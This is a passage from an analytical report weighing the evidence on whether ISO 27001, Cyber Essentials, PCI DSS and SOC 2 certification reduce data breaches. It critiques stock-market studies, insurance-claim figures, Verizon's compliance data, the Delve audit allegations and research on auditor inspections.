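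The two main studies of ISO 27001 found opposite stock market reactions to certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, by Deane and colleagues (2019), covers 111 announcements by firms in the United States and finds a positive reaction, which Malliouris and Simpson summarize as an average abnormal return of 0.72 percent over the day of the announcement and the day before. Malliouris and Simpson's own sample of 76 certifications, mostly outside the United States, had significantly negative returns.

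The difference may come from how the researchers chose their events. Deane and colleagues used announcements in news outlets such as Bloomberg and Reuters, and firms choose what to announce and when. Malliouris and Simpson used the date on the certificate, whether or not anyone publicized it. Of the 76 certificates in their sample, 58 belonged to subsidiaries, and few investors are likely to have noticed that one unit of a large group passed an audit.

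Malliouris and Simpson also studied 145 Cyber Essentials certifications at large British companies and found average returns of 0.6 to 1.1 percent, depending on the number of days counted. A few large gains raised those averages considerably. The median return was at most 0.35 percent, and over most of the periods about 54 percent of the returns were positive, which is not statistically different from half.

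Investors care about everything that affects profits, so even a large and consistent share price reaction to certification would not be evidence about breaches. A certificate can win contracts, and it costs money to get and keep. Malliouris and Simpson add that investors may take a new certificate as a hint that the firm has had a breach it didn't publicize. They also describe an earlier study in which shares rose after security investments that firms could exploit commercially and fell after investments intended only to improve security. If investors think this way, a firm's share price might fall even when its protection improves.

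The size of the reaction also suggests that avoiding breaches accounts for only a small part of it. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.72 percent is $72 million. If the company has a 2 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost it $50 million, and certification halves that chance, the expected saving is $500,000 a year. At that rate, it would take 144 years to save $72 million. Investors also had no published breach rates to rely on.

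The same objection applies to studies of company performance. Podrecca's doctoral thesis, *ISO/IEC 27001* (2023), found that certification had a positive financial effect among 143 firms listed in the United States. That is useful to a manager deciding whether to pay for an audit, but a firm can earn more because customers demand the certificate, even if its security doesn't improve.

### The Cyber Essentials insurance figure

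The five controls in Cyber Essentials are firewalls, secure configuration of computers, control over who can access data and services, malware protection and prompt security updates. The basic certificate requires a reviewed self-assessment, and for Cyber Essentials Plus an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Firms received 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, according to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

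The best-known claim for Cyber Essentials is that certified organizations make far fewer insurance claims. The reduction was first given as 80 percent, compared with organizations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the consultancy Pye Tait carried out, takes the figure from the NCSC's annual review for 2023, which used claims data for 2022.

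On October 23, 2024, the day DSIT published that evaluation, the minister for cyber security, Feryal Clark, gave a higher figure. In her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, given at an anniversary event, she said that "recent insurance data" showed that organizations with the certificate were 92 percent less likely to make a claim than those without it, and that the government could now "prove" that the scheme worked. She did not identify the insurer or the year, and left out the condition that both groups had the same policy. NCSC's web page *Cyber Essentials* instead attributes 92 percent fewer claims to organizations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place". An insurer can look up who holds a certificate, but it would have to inspect its customers to know who has the controls.

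Taken literally, the figures give relative risks of 0.2 and 0.08, much lower than would normally be expected from a single set of basic precautions. Claims data have advantages over the surveys in the previous section. They include only incidents serious enough to be worth claiming for, which excludes phishing emails that staff ignored, and because the policy is the same, both groups have the same cover.

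The government has published neither the number of claims nor the number of policies, so the rise from 80 to 92 percent fewer claims could reflect a better scheme, a different insurer or one claim more or less. If the two groups were equally large, 2 claims against 10 would be 80 percent fewer, and 1 against 12 would be 92 percent fewer. With 2 and 10 claims, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9 to 96 percent fewer. With 20 and 100, it runs from 68 to 88 percent.

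Selection probably accounts for part of the difference. In DSIT's evaluation, certified organizations thought they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway, and DSIT suggests that they may be more predisposed to security. They rated their concern about a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 among organizations never certified. About three quarters had also taken precautions beyond the five controls, so the certificate's apparent benefit in an insurer's figure would include the benefit of those precautions.

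However, selection would have to be extreme to produce the whole effect. In the earlier example, 80 percent of certified firms were careful, compared with a third of the others. Even if careful firms never made a claim, that mix would give a relative risk of 0.3, still higher than 0.2.

Differences in firm size could bias the comparison in either direction. According to the NCSC brochure, about 70 percent of basic certificates go to firms with fewer than 50 employees and 10 percent to large ones. Certified firms are therefore larger than typical British businesses, which should mean more claims. But the comparison is with other holders of the same policy, and nobody has published their sizes. The case most favorable to the certificate's critics is that all certified policyholders are small and all uncertified ones are large. In DSIT's breaches survey, large businesses were victims of cyber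 crime twice as often as small ones, so size alone would give a relative risk of 0.5. Combined with the extreme version of selection, that makes 0.15, or an 85 percent reduction, which is enough to explain the 80 percent figure but not the 92 percent.

The comparison of claims may also be skewed because Cyber Essentials comes with cyber liability insurance at no extra cost. If the certified group includes firms with this bundled policy, many of them did not seek insurance, whereas uncertified firms with the same policy presumably bought it because they expected to need it. Firms that got the policy for free may also be less likely to remember it after an incident. Either effect would reduce claims from certified firms without any change in security.

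A useless certificate could produce figures this good only if all these biases strongly favored it. It seems more likely that certification, or the work it requires, prevents some claims, and that the true effect is well below 80 percent. The insurer could narrow the estimate by publishing each year's claims and policies by firm size, with bundled policies listed separately. Better still, it could compare firms' claims before and after certification.

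One case comes closer to removing selection effects. St. James's Place, a large British wealth manager, required Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses, so careless firms had to certify along with careful ones. The NCSC reports that cyber security incidents fell by around 80 percent. But there is no comparison group, and the NCSC's summary does not define an incident. If the company acted after an unusually bad year, or introduced other security measures at the same time, incidents would have fallen anyway.

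Most customers of certified suppliers have not noticed a change. Clark said that organizations that require the certificate from third parties have fewer incidents through them, but in DSIT's survey only 8 percent of Cyber Essentials users had noticed a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57 percent said it was too difficult to gauge. The evaluation's other headline results are opinions, such as the 82 percent of users who were confident that the controls protect against common threats. Organizations that had never been certified were similarly confident about their security, which DSIT attributes to a likely overconfidence bias.

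### 200 vulnerabilities and four model firms

The other main evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from a test of its five controls. Such and colleagues (2015) sampled 200 vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its settings that an attacker can exploit over the internet. They worked out whether the controls would stop an attacker from using each flaw against four model firms. The controls wholly or partly mitigated 98.5 percent of the relevant vulnerabilities.

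DSIT's evaluation overstates this figure too. It rounds the figure to 99 percent and drops the words "wholly or partly", and a later passage says that the controls "stop up to 99%" of such vulnerabilities. A partly mitigated flaw may still let an attacker in, for instance if the control only slows the attack or limits the damage.

The study's baseline is a firm with none of the controls, where none of the vulnerabilities were mitigated. Few real firms are like that. In the UK government's longitudinal survey, 97 percent of medium and large businesses said they had firewalls covering their whole network. For a firm that already has most of the controls, getting certified mitigates far fewer vulnerabilities than the 98.5 percent figure suggests.

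A modelled firm also applies the controls everywhere, while a real firm can miss a laptop or answer an assessment question wrongly. Three quarters of the certificates issued in the year to March 2025 were for basic Cyber Essentials, in which no assessor tests the systems.

A more basic objection is that attackers don't pick vulnerabilities at random. Suppose a firm has 200 flaws and the controls deal with 197 of them. An attacker who tried one at random would fail 98.5 percent of the time, but one who scans the firm's systems can find the other three and get in. Attackers also favor newly discovered flaws that firms haven't yet patched. Cyber Essentials gives firms 14 days to apply security updates, so a compliant firm can be exposed during that time. Other attackers log in with a stolen password or trick an employee, and a sample of vulnerabilities provides little evidence of how often that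 works.

This objection is weaker for the attackers that Cyber Essentials is designed to stop. Someone who runs a ready-made tool against thousands of addresses usually has a few flaws to try and moves on when they fail. Closing most of the common holes should therefore prevent many of these intrusions, though nobody can convert 98.5 percent of vulnerabilities into a percentage of breaches without knowing which flaws the tools exploit. The study supports the view that the controls are worth having, but it does not show whether certified firms have fewer breaches.

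### ISO 27001 firms without the basic controls

ISO 27001 is more demanding than Cyber Essentials, but organizations certified to it don't necessarily have all five Cyber Essentials controls. DSIT's evaluation included 53 organizations that were certified to ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent of them (about 22) said they met only some of the controls.

That is possible because ISO 27001 lets a firm leave out controls if it justifies doing so, and limit the certificate to part of its systems. The sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 55 percent. The sample also excludes firms with both certificates, which have passed a check on all five controls, so the share among all ISO 27001 firms is probably lower. However, the firms reported their own compliance, and some may have overestimated it, which would make the measured share too low.

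The finding means that customers can't assume an ISO 27001 certificate covers what Cyber Essentials requires, though it doesn't prove that these firms suffer more breaches. Customers can ask a supplier whether each of the five Cyber Essentials controls applies to every device that can reach their data.

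## PCI DSS: compliance at the audit and at the breach

PCI DSS, the payment card standard, has the longest record linking compliance to breaches, and most of it comes from Verizon. The US telecommunications group assesses firms against the standard and also investigates card thefts, so it can compare breached firms with its assessment clients. It has published such comparisons since 2010.

Verizon also earns money from the standard. Its *Protect payment card data and your business* (2024) advertises more than 100 PCI assessors and a consulting business that goes back to 2002. A finding that compliant firms avoid breaches helps Verizon sell assessments, and a finding that compliance soon lapses helps it sell advice between assessments.

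### Breached firms and assessment clients

In 2010 Verizon reported that breached organizations were 50 percent less likely to be compliant than its PCI clients. In the comparison sample of about 200 client assessments from 2008 and 2009, 22 percent of clients met every requirement at the first examination, so about 11 percent of breached organizations would have been compliant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, compliant organizations had about 0.44 times the breach risk of noncompliant ones.

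The gaps on individual requirements were also wide. According to Network Computing's *Verizon PCI Report* (2010), 43 percent of clients met the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 19 percent of breached firms. For logging and monitoring, the figures were 39 and 15 percent, and for regular security testing they were 38 and 19 percent.

But Verizon measured the two groups differently. Assessors judged the clients on a scheduled visit, while forensic investigators judged the breached firms at the end of an investigation. The groups probably differed in other ways too. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that 96 percent of the breached organizations in Verizon's 2011 caseload were not compliant. Many of these were small and had failed their self-assessment or never done one. Such merchants are unlikely to hire Verizon for a full assessment.

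*PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches* (Eddy, 2011) reports a Ponemon Institute survey of 670 security practitioners, conducted for Imperva, a security vendor. Among compliant organizations, 64 percent reported no breach of card data in two years, compared with 38 percent of non-compliant ones. The breach rates were therefore 36 and 62 percent, a relative risk of 0.58. But the same people reported both the breaches and the compliance, and someone whose firm has just lost card data has good reason to doubt that it was compliant. Also, 88 percent of respondents did not agree that compliance had a positive effect on the number of breaches.

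### How fast compliance lapses

Verizon's compliance figures come mostly from interim checks, in which an assessor goes through the requirements and writes a draft report some months before the yearly assessment. Nearly all the firms have passed an earlier assessment, so the share that still meets every requirement shows how well firms stay compliant.

Compliance often doesn't last. Verizon's *Data Breaches Linked to Lack of PCI Standards Compliance* (2015) reports that 28 percent of firms were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. Later figures in Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) rise to a peak in 2016 and then mostly fall.

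| Year of check | Firms meeting every requirement | Average share of controls not in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The last two rows rest on few firms. The published percentages are consistent with 11 of 34 firms being compliant in 2022 and 9 of 63 in 2023. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 19 to 49 percent for 2022 and 8 to 25 percent for 2023. A few years earlier, Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. Verizon attributes part of the 2023 drop to the move to version 4.0 of the standard, and doesn't claim that its sample represents all firms.

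The drop also looks worse than it is because full compliance is all or nothing. The version of the standard in force in 2023 had 417 test procedures, and a firm that failed any one of them counted as non-compliant. Non-compliant firms lacked 13 percent of their controls on average in 2016, when more than half of the firms were fully compliant, but only about 5 percent in 2023.

Some of these failures matter more than others. The most common in 2023, found in 38.5 percent of assessments, involved the regular scans for known vulnerabilities. PCI DSS requires a scan every quarter, so a firm that missed one in spring will fail a check in autumn even if its systems are sound. Security Management's *Payment Problems* lists other reasons for failing, such as changes in staff duties and technology that its maker no longer supports. In about a quarter of the 2023 assessments, the firm had failed to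 install security patches on time, which gives an attacker a much more direct way in.

### No compliant firm among 300 breaches

Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that the company investigated nearly 300 payment card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and none of the firms was fully compliant with PCI DSS at the time of its breach.

Chance does not explain this record. If 28 percent of comparable firms were compliant at any moment and compliance did not affect the risk of a breach, the probability that ten breached firms would all be non-compliant would be 0.72 to the power of 10, or about 4 percent. For 300 breached firms, it would be practically zero. With that many firms, chance would be a reasonable explanation only if no more than about 1 percent of comparable firms were compliant.

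None of the 300 breached firms was compliant, so the true share of compliant firms among breach victims is probably below 1 percent. If 28 percent of comparable firms were compliant, compliance would have to prevent at least 97 percent of breaches to produce a share that low. That is about as implausible as HITRUST's figures, and it suggests that the measurement is flawed.

One likely problem is hindsight. Verizon judged a firm's compliance after the breach, when investigators already knew that something had failed. Intruders usually get in through a weakness that the standard covers. If they used an old server, the firm broke the patching rule. If they guessed a password, it broke the login rules, and if nobody noticed them for months, it broke the logging rule. Investigators need to find only one failure among hundreds of requirements to judge a firm noncompliant, and they know from the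 breach where to look. An ordinary assessor typically spends a week or two on a sample of systems, with no such clue.

For hindsight alone to produce this record, investigators would have to find a fault at nearly all the breached firms that an ordinary assessor would have passed. Suppose again that compliance has no effect and that an ordinary assessor would have passed 28 percent of breached firms. If investigators found a fault at 95 percent of those, the chance of finding no compliant firm among 300 would be only 1.5 percent. If they found one at 99 percent, it would be 43 percent. Hindsight would not need to be as strong if the victims were less compliant than Verizon's clients, as the many small merchants among the victims suggest. If an ordinary assessor would have passed only 10 percent of the victims, and investigators found a fault at 95 percent of those, the chance would be 22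 percent.

Digital Transactions' *It's Not Perfect, But PCI Helps Secure Card Data, Study Finds* reports that 19 percent of the breached organizations in Verizon's 2008 cases had claimed PCI DSS compliance or been found compliant at their last assessment. For the 2009 cases, the article reports that 21 percent had a passing assessment. Verizon investigated only 57 breaches that year, so this was at most a dozen firms.

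Lapses after the assessment explain part of the difference between 21 percent and none. If a fifth of the 300 firms in the later record had passed their last assessment, and 28 percent of those 60 were still compliant when breached, Verizon should have found about 17 compliant victims. Using the 4 percent left over in the 2011 caseload instead of a fifth, it should have found about three. Either the firms that stayed compliant were much safer, or investigators classified them as non-compliant once they knew about the breach, and the published figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

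eWeek reports that only 8.4 percent of organizations with a confirmed card breach met the logging requirement, while 83.5 percent of Verizon's assessed firms met it in 2016. Good logs help a firm catch an intruder early but don't keep anyone out, so this tenfold difference is much larger than logging itself could cause. That suggests the two groups differed in more than compliance.

A fairer test would be to send the same investigators, with the same instructions, to a random sample of firms that had not been breached. If they found a failure at nearly all of those firms too, the record of 300 would be very weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches.

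### The card industry's reply

The PCI Security Standards Council has given two answers to reports of breaches at compliant firms. The more sweeping one, which Vijayan (2015) describes, is that a fully compliant firm cannot be breached, so any breached firm was not fully compliant. This claim is true by definition, so no breach could count against the standard. Customers learn nothing about risk from it, because a supplier's compliance is disproved only after the data has been stolen.

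Firms that were non-compliant when they were breached can face fines, so a breached firm has a reason to insist that it was compliant, and those who would collect the fines have a reason to find that it wasn't.

The Council's chief technology officer, Troy Leach, gave its more careful answer in an interview on its blog. In *Council CTO on Verizon's Payment Security Report* (Goodspeed, 2017), he said that compliance describes a moment in time and holds only if the assessment included all the relevant systems. His example was a breach involving a wireless network that should have been assessed but wasn't. In *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (Goodspeed, 2018), he added that the Council does not enforce compliance and cannot see the survey data, but that the standard works when firms maintain it properly.

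This answer fits the evidence better. In more than a third of Verizon's 2008 cases, Digital Transactions reports, the attackers broke into a system that was not supposed to hold card data and so would have been outside the audit. But if this answer is right, the attestation is of limited use to customers, who can't tell from it whether the firm has kept up the controls since. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, says in Vijayan's article that many compliance decisions depend on the assessor's opinion, and that the required controls are not enough on their own to prevent a breach. If she is right, some compliant firms would be open to attack even if they maintained the controls perfectly.

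### What a yearly assessment can predict

Suppose a firm's breach rate is 1 percent a year while it is compliant and 3 percent while it is not. If every firm that passed stayed compliant, certified firms would have a third of the risk of firms that were never compliant. Now suppose the share still compliant falls steadily from 100 percent on the day of the assessment to 28 percent a year later. An average of 64 percent are then compliant during the year, so the breach rate is 1.7 percent, which is 0.57 times the rate for firms that were never compliant. If the share falls to 28 percent within three months and stays there, the breach rate is 2.3 percent, or 0.75 times the rate for those firms.

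The relative risk therefore depends a good deal on the date of the assessment. In the last month of the year, with 28 percent of firms still compliant, it is 0.81, even though the paperwork is the same as on the first day. Weiss (2015), in *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches*, reports a Verizon director's estimate that less than a third of firms were still compliant after six months, which is closer to the faster decline.

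This calculation probably exaggerates the loss of protection, because it treats a firm with one overdue scan like a firm that never had the controls. If most lapses are small, as the 2023 figures suggest, much of the benefit should remain. Wade Baker, then Verizon's director of risk intelligence, makes a similar argument in *Verizon* (Prince, 2010). He says firms "suck in their gut for inspection", but that tidying up once a year is better than constant erosion. He adds that the result is still useful as a best-case measure of a firm's security.

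A passing assessment is decent evidence that a firm knows how to meet the standard and recently did so. It is weak evidence about the firm's systems ten months later, and no evidence about servers added since or systems outside the assessment's scope. Buyers can predict breaches better by asking for the last four quarterly scans and the dates of recent patches, which are harder to improve just before an audit.

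The most needed number, the breach rate among firms with a current passing assessment, is still unavailable. Verizon's 21 percent and PECB's list of the largest breaches both mean little without the share of comparable unbreached firms that had also passed.

### Enforcement and card fraud

Firms might stay compliant for longer if lapses carried heavier penalties. In *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, Park and Hastings (2025) compared the standard with HIPAA, which protects health data in the United States, and two European Union laws, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and GDPR on personal data. They gave PCI DSS a success rate of 32 percent, against 92 percent for HIPAA, 70 percent for NIS2 and 87 percent for GDPR, and concluded that stronger enforcement goes with higher compliance.

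The four numbers measure different things. The 32 percent is Verizon's 2022 figure for the share of firms that met every PCI DSS requirement. The NIS2 figure is the projected share of EU countries, not firms, that would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025. For HIPAA and GDPR, Park and Hastings divided the number of penalties by the number of organizations, multiplied by 10,000 and subtracted the result from 1. For HIPAA in 2022, they used 22 penalties and 2.5 to 3 million organizations.

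The scores depend heavily on the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1,000 instead of 10,000, both laws would score about 99 percent. With 100,000, HIPAA would score about 20 percent and GDPR would score minus 34 percent. The method also gives a perfect score to a regulator that never punishes anyone, when a study of enforcement should give it a low one. Park and Hastings themselves cite a 2019 survey in which only 42 percent of organizations could answer people's requests for their own data within the GDPR's one-month limit.

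Park and Hastings' comparison of penalties is more informative. Industry sources put PCI DSS fines at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, or at most $1.2 million a year. That maximum is 0.00089 percent of annual revenue for a company with Meta's $134.9 billion, while the GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent. Park and Hastings also point out that the acquiring bank, which polices a merchant's compliance, earns money from that merchant and may hesitate to punish it for fear of losing its business.

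They cite thin evidence that PCI DSS reduces card fraud. One of their two sources is a master's thesis that reviews earlier research and case studies. The other is a book chapter with the same title as *An Integrated Security Governance Framework for Effective PCI DSS Implementation* (Nicho, Fakhry and Haiber, 2011), an article that proposes a way to manage compliance. Neither measures fraud at compliant and non-compliant merchants.

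Park and Hastings recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of each organization's compliance status rather than higher fines, which might lead merchants to stop accepting cards. Disclosure would also give researchers dated records of which organizations had passed before a breach, so they would not have to rely on investigators' judgments afterward.

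## SOC 2: judging the auditor when breach figures are missing

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of breach rates at firms with and without SOC 2 reports. SOC 2 has no equivalent of Verizon's case files for PCI DSS or the public database of ISO 27001 certificates. Accountants restrict each report to specified parties who know the provider's system, as Journal of Accountancy explains, and no central register records which firms have a report.

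Jordan Schoenfeld, an accounting researcher, got around this by collecting reports on large American companies by hand. *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024) reports that about 29 percent of S&P 500 companies had a SOC audit, a figure not limited to SOC 2. Its main results are about what these audits cover, which companies get them and what they cost, not breaches.

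A data set like this could support the missing comparison. The 29 percent is about 145 companies. If companies this size had a breach rate of 6 percent a year and a SOC audit halved it, a study would need about 750 firm-years in each group, which 145 companies would provide in just over five years. Finding a fair comparison group would be harder. Schoenfeld found that companies managing data for corporate customers are more likely to get a SOC audit, and these companies are also more attractive to thieves. Without adjusting well for this, a study could easily make the audited companies look worse than the unaudited ones.

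### Who hires the auditor

Without breach figures, a customer has to judge a SOC 2 report by how the auditor produced it, and the audited firm controls much of that process. The firm hires and pays the auditor, chooses which of the AICPA's criteria to cover, and writes the description of its own system and controls. For example, Ernst & Young audits Amazon Web Services (AWS), but AWS identified the 92 controls in scope, according to Schoenfeld's *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (2020). A provider with unreliable backups can leave out the availability criteria and still get a favorable and accurate opinion on security.

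There are good reasons for this arrangement. AWS couldn't let every customer send in its own auditors without serious disruption, so one auditor does the job for all of them. Management also knows its own services better than any accountant does. Auditors must follow the same independence rules as in financial audits and may not design or operate the controls they examine.

These rules do not stop the auditor from wanting to keep the client. Schoenfeld estimates that SOC audits add about $900,000 a year to what a large company pays its auditor. An auditor who reports many exceptions risks losing that income to a more lenient competitor. In the studies of financial audits that Schoenfeld reviews, higher audit-related fees are sometimes associated with better audits, sometimes with worse ones and sometimes with neither. Most of these studies don't separate SOC audits from less independent services,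 so they are weak evidence either way.

Liability gives auditors little reason to be careful, because audit firms typically bear none when a company with a SOC report suffers a breach. The risk falls mostly on customers. IANS, a security research firm, warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face liability and regulatory scrutiny.

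The remaining check on auditors is reputation. An auditor known for careless reports should lose clients, because their customers will reject its reports. But a customer usually sees only its own suppliers' reports, and one that files a report without reading it won't notice careless work. SOC 2 auditors also face less vetting than CMMC's outside assessors, who must be accredited. Any licensed accounting firm can offer SOC 2 examinations, subject to peer review, in which other accountants check its work.

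### Fast reports and the Delve allegations

Dozens of software companies sell tools that help firms get a SOC 2 report, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign the report, so they refer clients to accounting firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. The marketing sometimes refers to thousands of reports a year. If a firm with ten examiners signed 2,000 reports a year, each examiner would have little more than one working day per report.

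Several members of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2 criticized this business in the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, described reports that are identical except for the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the group, said that vendors try to dictate how an examination works without understanding the professional standards. These critics compete with the firms they criticize and probably charge more. They give no count of bad reports, so a customer can't judge from their complaints how common the problem is.

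The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. They have a strong case on collecting evidence. An auditor can use the software to pull data directly from a client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. The software can read the settings of every account, whereas a sample could miss the insecure ones. It can also repeat the check every day, which would catch the kind of lapse that Verizon found between PCI DSS assessments.

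But the software can only check systems that someone has connected to it. It would have missed the copied database at Larkfield, the invented payroll company, unless an auditor had asked where the data went. An auditor who depends on a vendor for clients may also be reluctant to ask awkward questions. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accepting an unrealistic deadline, or a referral from a platform that promises clients a favorable outcome, could cast doubt on an auditor's independence.

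The most serious allegations concern Delve, a startup founded in 2023. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it promised to get firms certified in days by using AI agents to collect evidence and write reports. One of its founders said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. In March an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company fabricated evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they were 100 percent compliant. DeepDelver also alleges that the audit firms simply approved what they received. The accusations cover ISO 27001 certificates as well as SOC 2 reports.

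The key evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports in which the auditors' conclusions were already written. Prewritten conclusions are a bad sign, but they don't prove that nobody tested the controls, since an auditor could have done so afterward and corrected the draft. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence because they should record what the auditors tested and when.

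The price is also a reason for suspicion. According to Captain Compliance, customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that included a Type 2 SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 and HIPAA, the US health data rules. At $300 an hour, that would buy 20 to 50 hours of work on all three, even if the software cost nothing. A startup with a dozen employees needs far less auditing than an S&P 500 company, but 50 hours is not much time to test how controls worked over several months and cover two other sets of rules.

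If the allegations are true, Delve's customers have certificates without the testing behind them. Comparing their breach rate with that of similar startups that used careful auditors would help show how much the testing matters. Following a thousand customers for two or three years would provide roughly the 2,300 firm-years needed to detect a difference between breach rates of 1 and 2 percent. The comparison would still have to account for selection, because firms that want a certificate in days may care less about security.

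The AICPA is exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that could give participating accounting firms a badge of quality. The badge would itself be a kind of certificate, so its value would depend on whether the AICPA denies it to firms that do poor work. Accountants can also report a firm to its state board of accountancy if it ignores the professional standards.

### Auditor inspections and breaches

*Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) provides the best evidence that better auditing prevents breaches, though it studies financial audits rather than SOC 2. Financial auditors must test the computer controls behind a company's accounts, such as restrictions on who can alter transaction records. Companies often keep customer data on the same systems, so fixing a weakness the auditor finds may protect that data too.

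Liu looked for events that improved some auditors' work and not others', because all listed companies must have their accounts audited, leaving no unaudited ones for comparison. One such event was an auditor's first inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of listed companies' auditors. Inspectors examine, among other things, how well an auditor tests its clients' computer controls. Different auditors had their first inspections in different years.

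Suppose the PCAOB first inspects one small accounting firm in 2006 and another in 2009. Between those years, the second firm's clients can serve as a comparison group for the first firm's clients. If the breach rate falls by 1 percentage point among the first firm's clients and by 0.6 points among the second's, the estimated effect of inspection is a fall of 0.4 points. In a 2023 manuscript of the same title, Liu (2023) did this for all the auditors at once with a regression:

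breach = α × inspected + firm–auditor effect + year effect + controls

"Breach" is 1 if the company had a breach that year and 0 otherwise, and "inspected" is 1 once the PCAOB has inspected its auditor. With the firm–auditor effect, Liu compares each company with itself under the same auditor, so the result can't come from careful companies switching to better auditors. The year effect removes trends that all companies share. The controls are size, losses and the share of assets that are not physical property. The coefficient α is the estimated change in the probability of a breach after the inspection.

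Liu's second test examined auditors with a breached client. An auditor may learn from the incident and ask its other clients harder questions. Liu therefore measured whether those other clients had fewer breaches afterward, compared with companies whose auditors had no breached client. The main version counts only clients in other states, because companies near the victim might have learned from the incident themselves.

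Both tests use breach records from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and cover 55,827 firm-years. The 95 percent confidence intervals below are calculated from Liu's published test statistics.

| Event | Change in yearly breach probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's first inspection | −0.4 points | −0.8 to 0.0 |
| Breach at another client, in a different state | −0.7 points | −1.1 to −0.3 |
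| Breach at another client, in any state | −1.5 points | −3.2 to +0.2 |
| Breach at another client, different state, comparing companies within the same state and year | −1.8 points | −4.8 to +1.2 |

A fall of 0.4 percentage points means one fewer breached company a year for every 250 clients. Liu describes this as a cut of about 20 percent, and the 0.7-point fall as a cut of about 40 percent. These percentages fit the breach rate of about 2 percent of firm-years in Liu's dissertation, *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?* (2020). But the 2023 manuscript has a rate of 1.2 percent, which would make the cuts about 33 and 58 percent, so the percentage point figures are safer to use.

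The inspection result is the weaker of the two. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and about 9 percent of the firm-years, roughly 5,000, come before the auditor's first inspection. At the average rate, about 60 of these would include a breach, but the actual number is probably lower because most belong to clients of small auditors. The PCAOB had already inspected the big auditors before the breach records begin in 2005. Breaches also began to fall a year before the inspections. Liu suggests that companies with weak data protection were preparing for a stricter audit, but the same pattern would appear if their risk was falling for some other reason.

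The test on breaches at other clients gives a clearer result in its main version. Liu found that the effect took at least two years to appear, which is plausible if auditors need time to change their methods. The dissertation reports a similar fall, 0.7 points, among the other clients of auditors who had a client correct its published accounts. But the result is less stable in the other versions of the test. The estimate for clients in any state is larger than the average breach rate, so it can be right only if these clients started with a risk well above average. When Liu compared companies only with others in the same state and year, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out an increase in breaches.

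Liu also checked whether the effect was larger at companies with more integrated computer systems. After an auditor's first inspection, the probability of a breach fell by 0.5 points at those companies and rose by 0.1 points at companies with less integrated systems. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). In 36 interviews, auditors and other professionals told Liu that a weakness found in financial systems can alert a company to problems elsewhere.

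According to its summary, the published article (Liu, 2025) changes the first test by using inspections that found faults in how auditors tested computer controls, and again finds fewer breaches among those auditors' clients. This is a better test of the mechanism because these auditors had a specific fault to correct. Liu acknowledges that the study can't observe companies' internal procedures, and does not claim that auditing is the best way to prevent breaches.

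These results are hard to apply to SOC 2 for two reasons. About three quarters of the breaches in Liu's data came from insiders mishandling data, such as losing an unencrypted laptop, and only a quarter were hacks or malware. The benefit also came from public oversight that SOC 2 auditors lack. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the PCAOB must inspect an auditor at least every three years, or every year if it has 100 or more listed clients, and must publish a report each time.

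This oversight has limits. The same blog post argues that the PCAOB is under pressure to overlook problems at the largest audit firms. *Does "Catching Up" on Technology Affect the Effectiveness of Increased Regulation?*, the American Accounting Association's summary of research on inspection reports from 2019 to 2024, describes persistent faults in how both large and small firms audited computer systems. These included failures to test controls at outside service providers, the kind of controls that SOC reports cover.

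Still, Liu's results are a reason to care who the auditor is. Most audited companies get nearly the same short opinion on their accounts, yet their breach risk seems to depend partly on how well the auditor did the work. The effect could be larger for SOC 2, where the auditor directly tests how a company protects customer data, but nobody has measured it.

### Control reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

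The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting, requires listed companies to report each year on their internal controls over financial reporting and to disclose serious weaknesses in them. These reports are the closest thing to SOC 2 reports with breach data attached.

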